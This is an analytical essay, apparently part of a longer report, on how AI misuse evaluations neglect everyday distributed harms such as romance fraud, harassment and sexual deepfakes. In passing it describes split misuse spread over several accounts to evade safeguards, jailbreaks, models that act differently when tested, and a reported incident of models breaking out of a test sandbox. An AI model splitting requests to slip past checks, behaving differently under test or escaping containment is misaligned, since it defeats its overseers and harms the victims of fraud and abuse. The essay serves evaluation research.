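# Coverage gaps in AI misuse evaluations for low-level, distributed harms

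## What misuse evaluations are, and what counts as a low-level, distributed harm

General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, can do many different tasks on request, including writing letters, translating text, producing pictures and finding faults in software. People who intend harm can use the same abilities. A misuse evaluation tests whether, and how much, an AI system helps people cause harm. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes and outside researchers run them too. Companies and governments rely partly on the results to decide whether a model is fit for release and what protections it needs.

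The best-known tests concern biological and chemical weapons and major cyberattacks, but much of the misuse on record is smaller in scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, lists fraud, blackmail, defamation, bullying and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms remain limited, according to the report. Whether the tests overlook such misuse depends on the kind of test and on how the misuse is defined.

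### Capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do a harmful task, or a safe task that resembles it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual methods. The cheapest is to ask the model a large set of questions. A second AI model marks the answers against a rubric that specialists wrote, and the evaluators check its marks against scores from human experts. A more demanding method is to let the model work as an agent, using software tools over many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, it has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Specialists may also test the model themselves, either working through a fixed scenario such as a particular crime or starting from an open goal like "make a lot of money".

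To find out what a determined offender could get out of a model, evaluators have to push it to its best performance. They rewrite the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, give it better tools, and get around its protections. Anthropic took this approach when it measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. The score therefore estimates what the model can do and doesn't show what an ordinary user would get from the product on sale.

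That second matter is the business of safeguard tests, in which evaluators send harmful requests and see whether the model declines or some other protection stops it. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. But a refusal by the model is only one safeguard among several. In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute distinguishes system safeguards, which keep a person with access from getting harmful results, from access safeguards, which keep the person out altogether, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others working over time. It recommends that a developer proceed in five steps:

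1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. List the safeguards planned for the product.
3. Collect evidence that they work, for instance from a fixed set of harmful requests or from red-teaming (deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system produce harmful results, in order to find its weaknesses).
4. Plan regular re-testing, since new ways round the safeguards keep appearing.
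5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

This procedure can also be used for harms that are not catastrophic. The requirements in step one can come from a company's ordinary usage policy, so the process can start from a ban on fraud or on weapons work.

A refusal rate also depends heavily on what the evaluators send and how they send it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often than the earlier Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations, differences that an average over all topics would hide.

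Safeguards can also block legitimate requests, and this problem is greatest for everyday misuse. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that a model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent. A safeguard that stops it from writing phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information) will probably also block some innocent emails. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals, so evaluators also need to measure how often it refuses legitimate users.

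Uplift studies come closest to measuring what ultimately matters, which is how much an AI system adds to what an offender could do without it. In a typical study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without, and the uplift is the difference between their results. The AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) named existing tools such as internet search as the baseline for comparison.

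Two biology studies show how much an evaluation's result can depend on the task. Carter Musheno describes both in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times their odds would mean a success rate of about 54%.) In the other, 153 participants did the work in a real laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing several stages of it. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for later models. Still, a study of how well people write a plan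 can easily mislead readers about how well they would carry it out.

Human studies of this kind are slow and expensive. The AI Security Institute says they are not practical for every domain of concern, and it tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days and can cover many areas. Worrying results lead to one or two weeks of closer manual testing, and the most serious cases lead to several weeks of full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study. A harm that the automated tests don't cover is unlikely to reach the later tiers.

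The kind of test matters a good deal for everyday misuse. An evaluator would learn almost nothing by testing whether a chatbot can write an affectionate message to a stranger, because any current one can. A fraudster is more likely to gain speed, volume and fluency in languages he does not speak. Musheno allows for such gains in the CSIS essay. He considers a capability dangerous when it weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm, and significantly so when it widens the range of people who can cause the harm or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they do it. He also stresses what AI leaves undone. A model can write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it, and by the same reasoning it can write a fraudster's messages without supplying the bank accounts that receive the money.

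### System cards and benchmarks

The results of this work reach the public mainly through system cards and model cards. A system card explains how a developer trained and tested an AI system. Some companies also publish model cards, which cover the same things for the model at the system's core. Only part of a system card concerns misuse. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a system card that OpenAI published on October 7, 2026, includes tests with challenging prompts and with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), but it also has sections on health answers, false statements that the model presents as fact, and whether the model obeys restrictions. Readers have to separate the misuse tests from the rest to see how much misuse testing a company has reported.

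A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, which lets evaluators compare systems. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, count how many deal with fraud or harassment, and run them again. A system card may give a score without the requests behind it, so readers cannot always make the same checks. Public benchmarks also have defects. Bengio and colleagues note that many become "saturated", meaning that most models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Developers may have accidentally trained a model on the questions used to test it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good refusal rate on a benchmark may not carry over to real use.

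### Two meanings of "distributed"

The catastrophic threshold is the level of possible harm or dangerous capability at which developers' safety frameworks, and some laws, require special tests or safeguards. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons show roughly where such thresholds lie. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at "CB-1" could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At "CB-2", it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

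A low-level harm is one where a single instance, such as one person being defrauded, falls far below thresholds of this sort. The term describes scale, not how much the victim suffers. Someone who loses her savings, or finds a fabricated sexual video of herself circulating at work, may not recover for years. A distributed harm is spread over many victims or many offenders, so the total is large even though no single event stands out.

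Suppose one man runs a romance scam against 400 people. A chatbot helps him write to each of them in their own language, and after some weeks he asks them all for money to meet an emergency. If 60 of them send $5,000 each, he takes $300,000. A thousand men doing the same would take $300 million, though no single day or payment would stand out as the disaster. Now suppose someone asks a chatbot for help planning a single mass-casualty attack with a chemical weapon. The attack would kill many people at one place and time if it succeeded, but it may well fail and do no harm. Comparing the two cases requires estimating expected harm, which is the probability or frequency of an event multiplied by the harm it does.

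The many offenders don't have to be professionals. Bengio and colleagues cite reports from schools of students using "nudify" apps to make pornographic images of classmates, most of whom were girls. Each case has its own offender and victim, and no organisation is behind them.

"Distributed" can also describe, in a separate sense, how an offender uses the AI system. Split misuse is one harmful project divided over several requests, sessions or accounts, each of which may look harmless. The man with the romance scam might ask for a warm dating profile on Monday, a translation of a message about a sick daughter on Wednesday, and a polite reminder about a bank transfer on Friday. A chatbot that saw only one of these requests would have little reason to refuse it. The planner of the chemical attack could likewise use one account for the chemistry and another for the logistics.

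Distributed harm and split misuse can each occur without the other. If the fraudster asks once for a complete script and pastes it into 400 conversations, the harm is distributed but the misuse is not split. The attack planned through several accounts is split misuse, but its harm would fall in one place. A test that judges one request at a time can miss a split project of any size, including a catastrophic one. Distributed harms pose a problem before testing begins, because someone must first decide that an event as small as one fraud deserves a test.

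Some cases are hard to classify as low-level, distributed harms. Fraudsters have used fake audio and video of executives to obtain single transfers of millions, which is a large loss for a fraud but tiny compared with the harm a weapon could cause. An influence operation may reach a whole electorate without noticeably harming any one reader. No list of low-level harms will be permanent, because the definition depends on thresholds that companies and legislators can change.

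### Where misuse ends

Misuse requires a user who intends harm. Hoffmann drew much the same line after studying more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. She identifies six mechanisms by which AI causes harm, three intentional (systems designed for harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional (errors and bias, failures of human oversight, and side effects of putting a working system in the wrong setting). An algorithm that wrongly rates Black defendants as likely to reoffend does serious harm distributed across many people, but a misuse evaluation is the wrong tool for finding it because the harm can occur without anyone intending it.

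Some dramatic events also fall outside misuse because no user intended the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a cybersecurity test, its models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to the CSIS essay, a model can be dangerous because it obeys a malicious user or because it does things its operators never intended. The break-in is the second kind, even though it used the hacking skills that cyber misuse tests measure.

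Hoffmann's category of misuse is narrower than the one that matters here. She uses the word only for cases in which the user intends harm and the developer does not, so she classifies nudify apps as harm by design. The distinction makes little difference to victims, and a person who uses such an app plainly intends what it does, but it matters a great deal for testing because a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs has no reason to test whether its app can be misused. Better pre-release tests at the large laboratories might not reduce that part of the harm. Hoffmann adds that outsiders often cannot tell which model a harmful product uses, so the record of a case may not show whether a general-purpose model was involved.

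Incident records also mix misuse with malfunction. In the AI Incident Database, the most prominent mechanism is system failure. Anyone using a total from such a record to measure misuse has to exclude the failures first.

### Two versions of the claim

The complaint that misuse tests neglect everyday harms can mean that developers' pre-release tests concentrate on catastrophic harms or, more broadly, that misuse tests as a whole, including public benchmarks, miss everyday misuse. People can easily confuse the two claims.

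The narrow claim, about developers' own tests, could be true even if the broad one, about all tests, is false. Developers might spend nearly all their effort on weapons and hacking while academics fill public benchmarks with requests for scam letters and harassing messages. But if tests as a whole miss everyday misuse, developers' tests almost certainly miss it too, because they are part of that whole.

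The two claims also need different evidence. A researcher judging the narrow one has to rely largely on what companies disclose in their frameworks and system cards. Space in a document is a poor measure of effort, since a company may run fraud tests that it never reports, or give one line to a test with thousands of prompts. "Concentrate" also refers to proportions, so a developer that tests refusals on drugs, surveillance and child safety, as Anthropic does, could still be concentrating on biology if most of its money and its best specialists go there.

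A researcher can check the broad claim by listing what the available tests contain and comparing the list with records of what offenders actually do. The result will depend on the definition of coverage, which here means the share of relevant harms, offenders, languages and settings that a set of tests examines. A benchmark with 50 fraud requests covers fraud as a topic, but if all 50 are single messages in English that openly state their criminal purpose, it does not cover the man with 400 correspondents, who writes in several languages and never mentions fraud.

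## How evaluators choose which harms to test, and why catastrophe comes first

No developer can test a model for every possible misuse, so developers have to choose which ones to test. The largest AI companies start from a safety framework, a published document describing which dangers the company will test for and what it will do about them. The company first names a severe outcome, such as a biological attack. It then defines a capability threshold, the point at which a model could make that outcome much more likely, and its evaluators write tests to tell whether a model has crossed it. A company can leave out fraud and harassment at the first step, when it chooses which severe outcomes to name.

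### From a severe outcome to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out these steps in detail. The second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still judging new models by it in August 2026. By severe harm the company means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". It gives its closest attention to what it calls tracked categories, and a capability has to meet five criteria to become one:

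1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Evaluators can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe in the sense just given.
4. The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.
5. People would feel the harm at once, or could do nothing feasible to remedy it.

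Three capabilities qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At "Critical", a model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

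A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for terrorism with known biological or chemical agents if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating such a threat. Novices are people with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. An evaluator can derive most of the test from this threshold. The test needs novices, a safe task that resembles making a known agent, and a comparison between those who have the model and those who don't.

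Musheno's essay for CSIS gives a more general list of what such a test should specify, including the harmful outcome, the offender and his existing resources, the bottleneck the model removes, and how much he gains as a result. The evaluator should also record which human steps and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders.

An evaluator could fill in that list for smaller harms too, such as the man's romance scam. He already has bank accounts and one language, his bottleneck is the time it takes to write to 400 people in many languages, and the gain is the number of victims he can handle in a week. Fraud is missing because companies choose to start from other outcomes.

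Deciding whether test results show that a model has passed a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) admits that the company cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model Astra.

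*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. Even for catastrophic harms, then, a score does not automatically stop a release.

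### What the frameworks and laws count as severe

Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its policy, in version 3.4 since July 8, 2026, gives no casualty figure for such risk. The policy's misuse thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Other thresholds cover the automation of research and AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them.

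Three other texts matter here. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, binds the developers it covers.

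| Text | What counts as severe | Misuse that it names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks |
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats or destabilised global systems; no figure | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe harm; no figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
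| EU code of practice | "Systemic" risk; no casualty figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight |

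Harmful manipulation comes closest to everyday misuse, but Google DeepMind's threshold covers only manipulation powerful enough to cause severe harm at scale, so deceiving one pensioner would fall far below it. The EU code is broader because it also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond those it names, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could therefore decide to include sexual deepfakes. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also handles the legal definitions in separate documents.

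Whether many small frauds can count as a catastrophe depends on how the definition is worded. The thousand romance scammers would together take $300 million. Under SB 53, adding more scammers would never produce a catastrophic risk, because each fraud is a separate incident and a person directs it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no single-incident rule, so in principle the losses could add up, though it would take roughly 670,000 scammers to reach $200 billion.

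Even then, fraud would fit OpenAI's other criteria poorly. Romance scams existed in 2021, although the company's wording on scale and cost allows the argument that cheap, fluent fraud in every language is new. Fraud also fits the fifth criterion poorly, because the losses build up over months and banks and courts can sometimes reverse part of them.

OpenAI has made something close to an exception for hacking. It lists a distributed harm, an automated rise in "the volume of existing cyberattacks", among the risks associated with its High cyber threshold. An evaluator who wanted to include fraud could reasonably ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to it. OpenAI might answer that hacking, unlike fraud, can also bring down a power grid, but that answer concerns a single large event and doesn't address the argument about volume.

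### What can hold up a release

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, contains both kinds of test, but their results have different consequences.

- **Tests with consequences set in advance.** These include the chemical and biological weapons tests and the other tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model can help novices make known weapons, the company has promised protections that include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), controls on who may have exemptions, and continual attempts to break the safeguards. Cyber tests also determine safeguards and access, although the policy has no separate cyber threshold.
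- **Tests that the company reports.** These cover requests that touch on the Usage Policy, which is the company's list of forbidden uses, along with user wellbeing, bias and integrity. Fraud, harassment and sexual content belong here. Sexual deepfakes barely arise, because Claude mainly produces text and code, and a reader would have to look at the card of an image or video generator.

Results in the second group were mixed. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations and rarely refused innocent requests on sensitive subjects. Standing safety instructions on the company's own website improved its behaviour. Anthropic still released the model to the public. That may have been sensible, since a small decline from a high level need not put many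 people at risk, but the company had not published a score below which it would have held the model back.

Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, citing a large increase in capabilities. *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, says that the restriction came from the model's hacking skills and that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it.

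The same model had also become a little worse at handling ordinary harmful requests. *Section 8*, from the same set of summaries, records that it responded harmlessly to 97.84% of them, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. The share of harmful requests that got a bad response therefore nearly tripled, from under 1% to just over 2%. These figures were in an appendix, and Anthropic did not give them as a reason for the restriction.

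The Mythos Preview case also shows that a company can restrict a model because of a danger that its formal policy doesn't require it to act on, so a bad enough fraud result could in principle lead to the same response. Anthropic (2026) confirms in its record of changes to the policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models altogether so that safety and security measures could keep up. However, everyday harms lack any advance commitment that a bad result will lead to action.

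Anthropic also uses cybersecurity and biology risks to decide who can access its strongest models. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone because it has strong safeguards in those two areas, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Some of the effort behind the tests follows the same priorities. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a project to build an internal method that finds ways round the company's classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward scheme. The project focused on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic completed it ahead of schedule in October 2026. Anthropic also updates some of its tests for everyday harms. For Claude Sonnet 5, it revised those on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changes in how people misuse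 models. But revising a set of test conversations takes much less work than matching hundreds of motivated attackers. The documents don't show how much money or staff time went to either, so they support the claim that developers concentrate on catastrophe but can't be used to estimate by how much.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

OpenAI says in a footnote that it set the high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their magnitude. Several arguments support this approach, some better than others.

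Irreversibility is probably the most familiar reason for testing catastrophic harms first. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, and there would be no way to compensate the millions of people an attack killed. Smaller harms can also be permanent. A woman may never get every copy of a fabricated sexual image of her taken down, for example. But after a thousand frauds, the courts, banks and hospitals still work, and they can help the victims and adapt to the offenders. A disaster worse than Covid-19 could damage the institutions that people would need for the recovery. This is a good argument for testing early and thoroughly whether AI can help people make biological weapons. It is weaker for most cyberattacks, because victims usually survive them and repair the damage.

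A related argument is that testing before release matters most where waiting for evidence would do the most harm. If a model turns out to write persuasive scam letters, the developer can study the complaints and the accounts involved, then change its safeguards within weeks. But the first case of an engineered pandemic might itself be the disaster. OpenAI similarly notes that developers may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

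The argument assumes, though, that someone is learning from the smaller harms, and systematic data on those are still limited. Meanwhile, people lose their savings while the developer learns. Tests for catastrophes are also unusually hard to check because catastrophes are rare. Evaluators can compare a fraud test with thousands of actual frauds. But the two biology studies described earlier, one on written protocols and one in a laboratory, gave very different impressions of how much AI helps, and there have been too few real attacks to show which is the better guide.

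Developers also put catastrophe first because other policies and institutions deal with many lesser harms. Anthropic says catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns the risk of AI persuasion to rules on how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations into misuse. Police forces and consumer law already deal with fraud and harassment, but nobody has a comparable routine for engineered pandemics, so the frameworks focus on that larger gap.

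The strength of this argument depends on whether the other bodies measure anything before a model is released. System cards show that the Usage Policy does lead to such measurements. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of Usage Policy areas, wellbeing, child safety and bias.

But tests of this kind mostly measure how a model responds to requests that evaluators have written, and don't measure how many more victims a fraudster could reach with the model's help. Investigations into misuse start from real user accounts, so they can begin only once people are using the product. Police and consumer agencies generally act after a complaint, and their job is to find an offender or a dishonest company. A police force that handles 500 romance scams a year learns little about which of two chatbots would have made them easier, and only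 after both have been released. Government testers such as the AI Security Institute are a partial exception, since their specialists sometimes work through a particular crime with a model before its release.

So the division of labour is real but unequal. Developers handle catastrophic misuse with capability tests, safeguards and conditions for release, and everyday misuse with refusal tests before release and investigations after it. With little effort and no new science, a developer could narrow the difference by stating in advance which fraud or harassment result would delay a launch.

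Scarce expertise is a further reason for setting priorities, but it only partly justifies testing for catastrophe first. A virologist's time is expensive, so it makes sense to spend it on the worst dangers. But fraud tests need fraud investigators, bank staff and people who work with victims, who are not in short supply for the same reasons. The two programmes would compete for money and management attention, which are less scarce at large AI companies than virologists are.

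How much testing each kind of harm deserves depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. A small chance of millions of deaths can outweigh a great many certain frauds in expected harm, but whether it does depends on how small the chance is.

### Critics who want a longer list

Some security specialists think the companies have chosen too narrow a set of catastrophes. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that testers concentrate too heavily on one scenario, in which a lone terrorist makes a pandemic virus. They say testers give less attention to terrorist groups and states, and to chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. Making sarin, a nerve agent, involves entirely different technical steps from making a virus, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other.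 They add that some companies publish results on pandemics without detailing whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

OpenAI's framework supports Hersman and Nelson on one point. It puts biological and chemical threats in the same category but prioritizes biological tests, because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. If Hersman and Nelson are right about the chemistry, a model could become dangerously good at helping with nerve agents while its biology scores stayed below the threshold. OpenAI promises safeguards against both kinds of threat, which reduces the risk but doesn't fix the weakness in the measurement.

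They also suggest that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so testers who ignore the smaller attack would miss an early warning. This is plausible, but they give no examples.

In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organisation, considers smaller-scale attacks. He points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and ordinary explosives. He thinks AI is most likely to make such attacks more effective, because technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failure. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people with crude devices, while the Oklahoma City bomber killed 168 with a much larger bomb. Brobst attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics,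 which AI can help with. He asks companies to hire specialists in conventional weapons and to consider how probable a threat is as well as its magnitude.

An attack on the scale of Oklahoma City illustrates the gap he means. It would cause far fewer casualties than the thousands in OpenAI's definition. It would exceed the figure of 50 in California's SB 53, but the law still would not count help with planning it as a catastrophic risk, because the weapons the law names do not include conventional explosives. His evidence about the companies is thinner, because he relies on their hiring, grants and risk reports and does not examine their tests.

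Both articles are about middle-sized attacks, so they only partly support a claim about everyday harms. Brobst's point about probability may apply to fraud as well, because if frequent attacks that each kill a few people deserve testing as the deaths add up, frequent frauds may deserve it as the losses add up. The comparison is limited, since a bombing kills people, makes the news and sets off a large investigation, whereas a romance scam may go unnoticed by anyone but the victim. Neither article mentions fraud, harassment or sexual deepfakes. A company could follow all their testing advice, hire chemists and explosives experts, and still have no new tests for any of the three.

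## Checking what existing test suites cover

An evaluator can check whether existing tests cover fraud, harassment and sexual deepfakes by reading the tests and counting how many address each harm. Evaluators usually run tests in suites, which are collections of requests or tasks scored in a common way, such as public benchmarks. An audit compares a suite's contents with a list of harms, and it requires patience more than expertise. At a minute per item, one person could read a suite of 5,000 items in about 83 hours.

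### How to audit a suite

The audit has five steps:

1. List the harms the suite ought to cover, before looking at the suite's own categories.
2. Read each test item and assign it to one harm on the list, or to none.
3. Count the items for each harm.
4. Record what each item assumes about the offender, the language, the number of turns in the conversation and the severity of the harm.
5. Count again within each harm, and look for combinations that never occur.

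An auditor has to list the harms before examining a test suite, because the suite's own headings don't show what is missing. The list could draw on criminal law, companies' usage policies and records of real cases. "Fraud" is too broad an entry, since a romance scammer and someone who sends false invoices need different help. The list should also include weapons and cyberattacks, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the suite covers catastrophic harms better than everyday ones.

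In the second step, the auditor should judge prompts by what an offender could do with the answer, because the suite's labels can be a poor guide to that. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on prompts all labelled "violent wrongdoing", some of which asked for help with planning while others were role-play in a story.

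Someone else should independently code at least a sample of the items. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of published tests of AI models, two people made 390 of the judgements separately and gave the same score in 333 (85%).

Auditors may find it harder to agree on what counts as harmful. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who build safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on this, and that his team needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling. An auditor who codes harassment tests should expect similar trouble and publish the disputed items along with the totals.

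Suppose an auditor has coded an invented suite of 400 items and got these results:

| Harm | Items | Purpose hidden | Not in English | Several turns | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Harassment | 60 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 150 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 6 |
| Cyberattacks | 100 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 2 |

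Fraud makes up a fifth of the suite, but at least 56 of the 80 fraud items are single messages in English that openly state a criminal purpose. (This subtracts the table's counts of 10, 8 and 6 from 80. The number is higher if some items are counted in more than one column.) No fraud item has all three of the features in the table, although the romance scam described earlier does. A model could refuse all 56 plain requests and still help with that scam every time.

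The ten deepfake items make up only 2.5% of the suite. A model that complied with all ten and refused everything else would have a refusal rate of 97.5%, which looks excellent. The auditor should ask for results for each harm as well as the overall score.

Even the count of 80 fraud items may overstate coverage. If the suite's makers wrote eight requests and produced ten versions of each by changing the names and sums of money, the suite contains only eight fraud scenarios. Recording the offender in each item can reveal a similar problem. If all 60 harassment items involve a stranger insulting a public figure, none of them tests whether the model would help a man frighten a former partner whose habits and address he already knows.

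An empty cell can be acceptable, because there are far more possible combinations than anyone could test, and many hardly ever occur. The table shows an evaluator where the gaps are, but deciding which ones matter requires evidence of how offenders work.

### How public benchmarks test the harms they include

Yu and colleagues did a similar audit on a large scale, although they coded whole benchmarks rather than single items. They searched papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, along with a preprint library, and then read the abstracts to find papers in English that introduced a safety benchmark. They coded the benchmarks in batches until new batches revealed no new patterns, which happened at about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. A second team member checked each person's coding.

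Yu and colleagues found the following:

| What the benchmark does | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests known risks with fixed triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Ties its definitions to an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
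| States explicitly which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

A "fixed trigger" is a prompt or pattern that the benchmark's makers chose in advance, such as a standard list of jailbreaks. The 170 benchmarks could still test for everyday harms such as fraud and harassment, since these are known risks too. But the figure suggests that a benchmark that includes fraud will probably test it with the same few wordings each time. Fixed wordings let evaluators compare this year's model with last year's, but a fraudster who gets a refusal can rephrase his request.

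Of the remaining 40 benchmarks, 33 look for new forms of risks that people already expect, for instance by having a program rewrite prompts until one gets past the model's safeguards. Five cover problems that researchers know from other fields but rarely treat as safety issues. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

The 143 single-turn benchmarks can't detect split misuse, and the other 67 may not be much better. A five-turn conversation in one sitting differs from requests that arrive over a week from three accounts. A benchmark would have to imitate requests spread out in this way to show whether a company's safeguards can detect them.

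Pass-or-fail scoring gives equal weight to a model's help with a fake concert ticket, a plan to empty a pension fund and a recipe for nerve gas. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, 14 base the grades on earlier research, industry standards or companies' usage policies. The others rely on their makers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or have grades with no stated basis. To find out whether a suite tests small harms or large ones, an evaluator would usually have to grade the items from scratch.

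These counts have several limits. Yu and colleagues defined safety broadly, including bias, privacy and robustness. Single questions may work well in a test for racial bias, which has no offender who might send a second message, so the share of single-turn tests among misuse benchmarks alone could be higher or lower than 68%. Their search also required the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming", so it would have missed a set of scam requests whose title and abstract used none of those terms. Yu and colleagues describe the counts as indicative, not precise.

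The biggest limitation here is that they classified risks by how well people understand them, not by type of harm. We therefore can't tell from their totals how many of the 210 benchmarks contain anything about fraud, impersonation or sexual deepfakes.

Well-known public benchmarks cover some everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. AIR 2024, which is based on a classification of AI risks, includes self-harm, hate and toxicity, sexual content, and violence and extremism. HarmBench includes requests that infringe copyright.

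Checking coverage also requires reading the items, because these headings don't show exactly which harms are tested. A request for a sexual story and a request for a fake nude picture of a classmate could both go under "sexual content", but only the second has a victim who never agreed to it. "Hate" may include a slur aimed at a whole group but not a campaign against one woman.

Overall scores, like headings, can hide differences between kinds of request. On AIR 2024, Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, refused 84% of requests overall, but 98% of those about self-harm and only 69% of those about sexual content. HarmBench reports a single attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful result, across very different kinds of request, and Yu and colleagues criticise it for obscuring the differences between them.

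### Whether public benchmarks neglect catastrophe too

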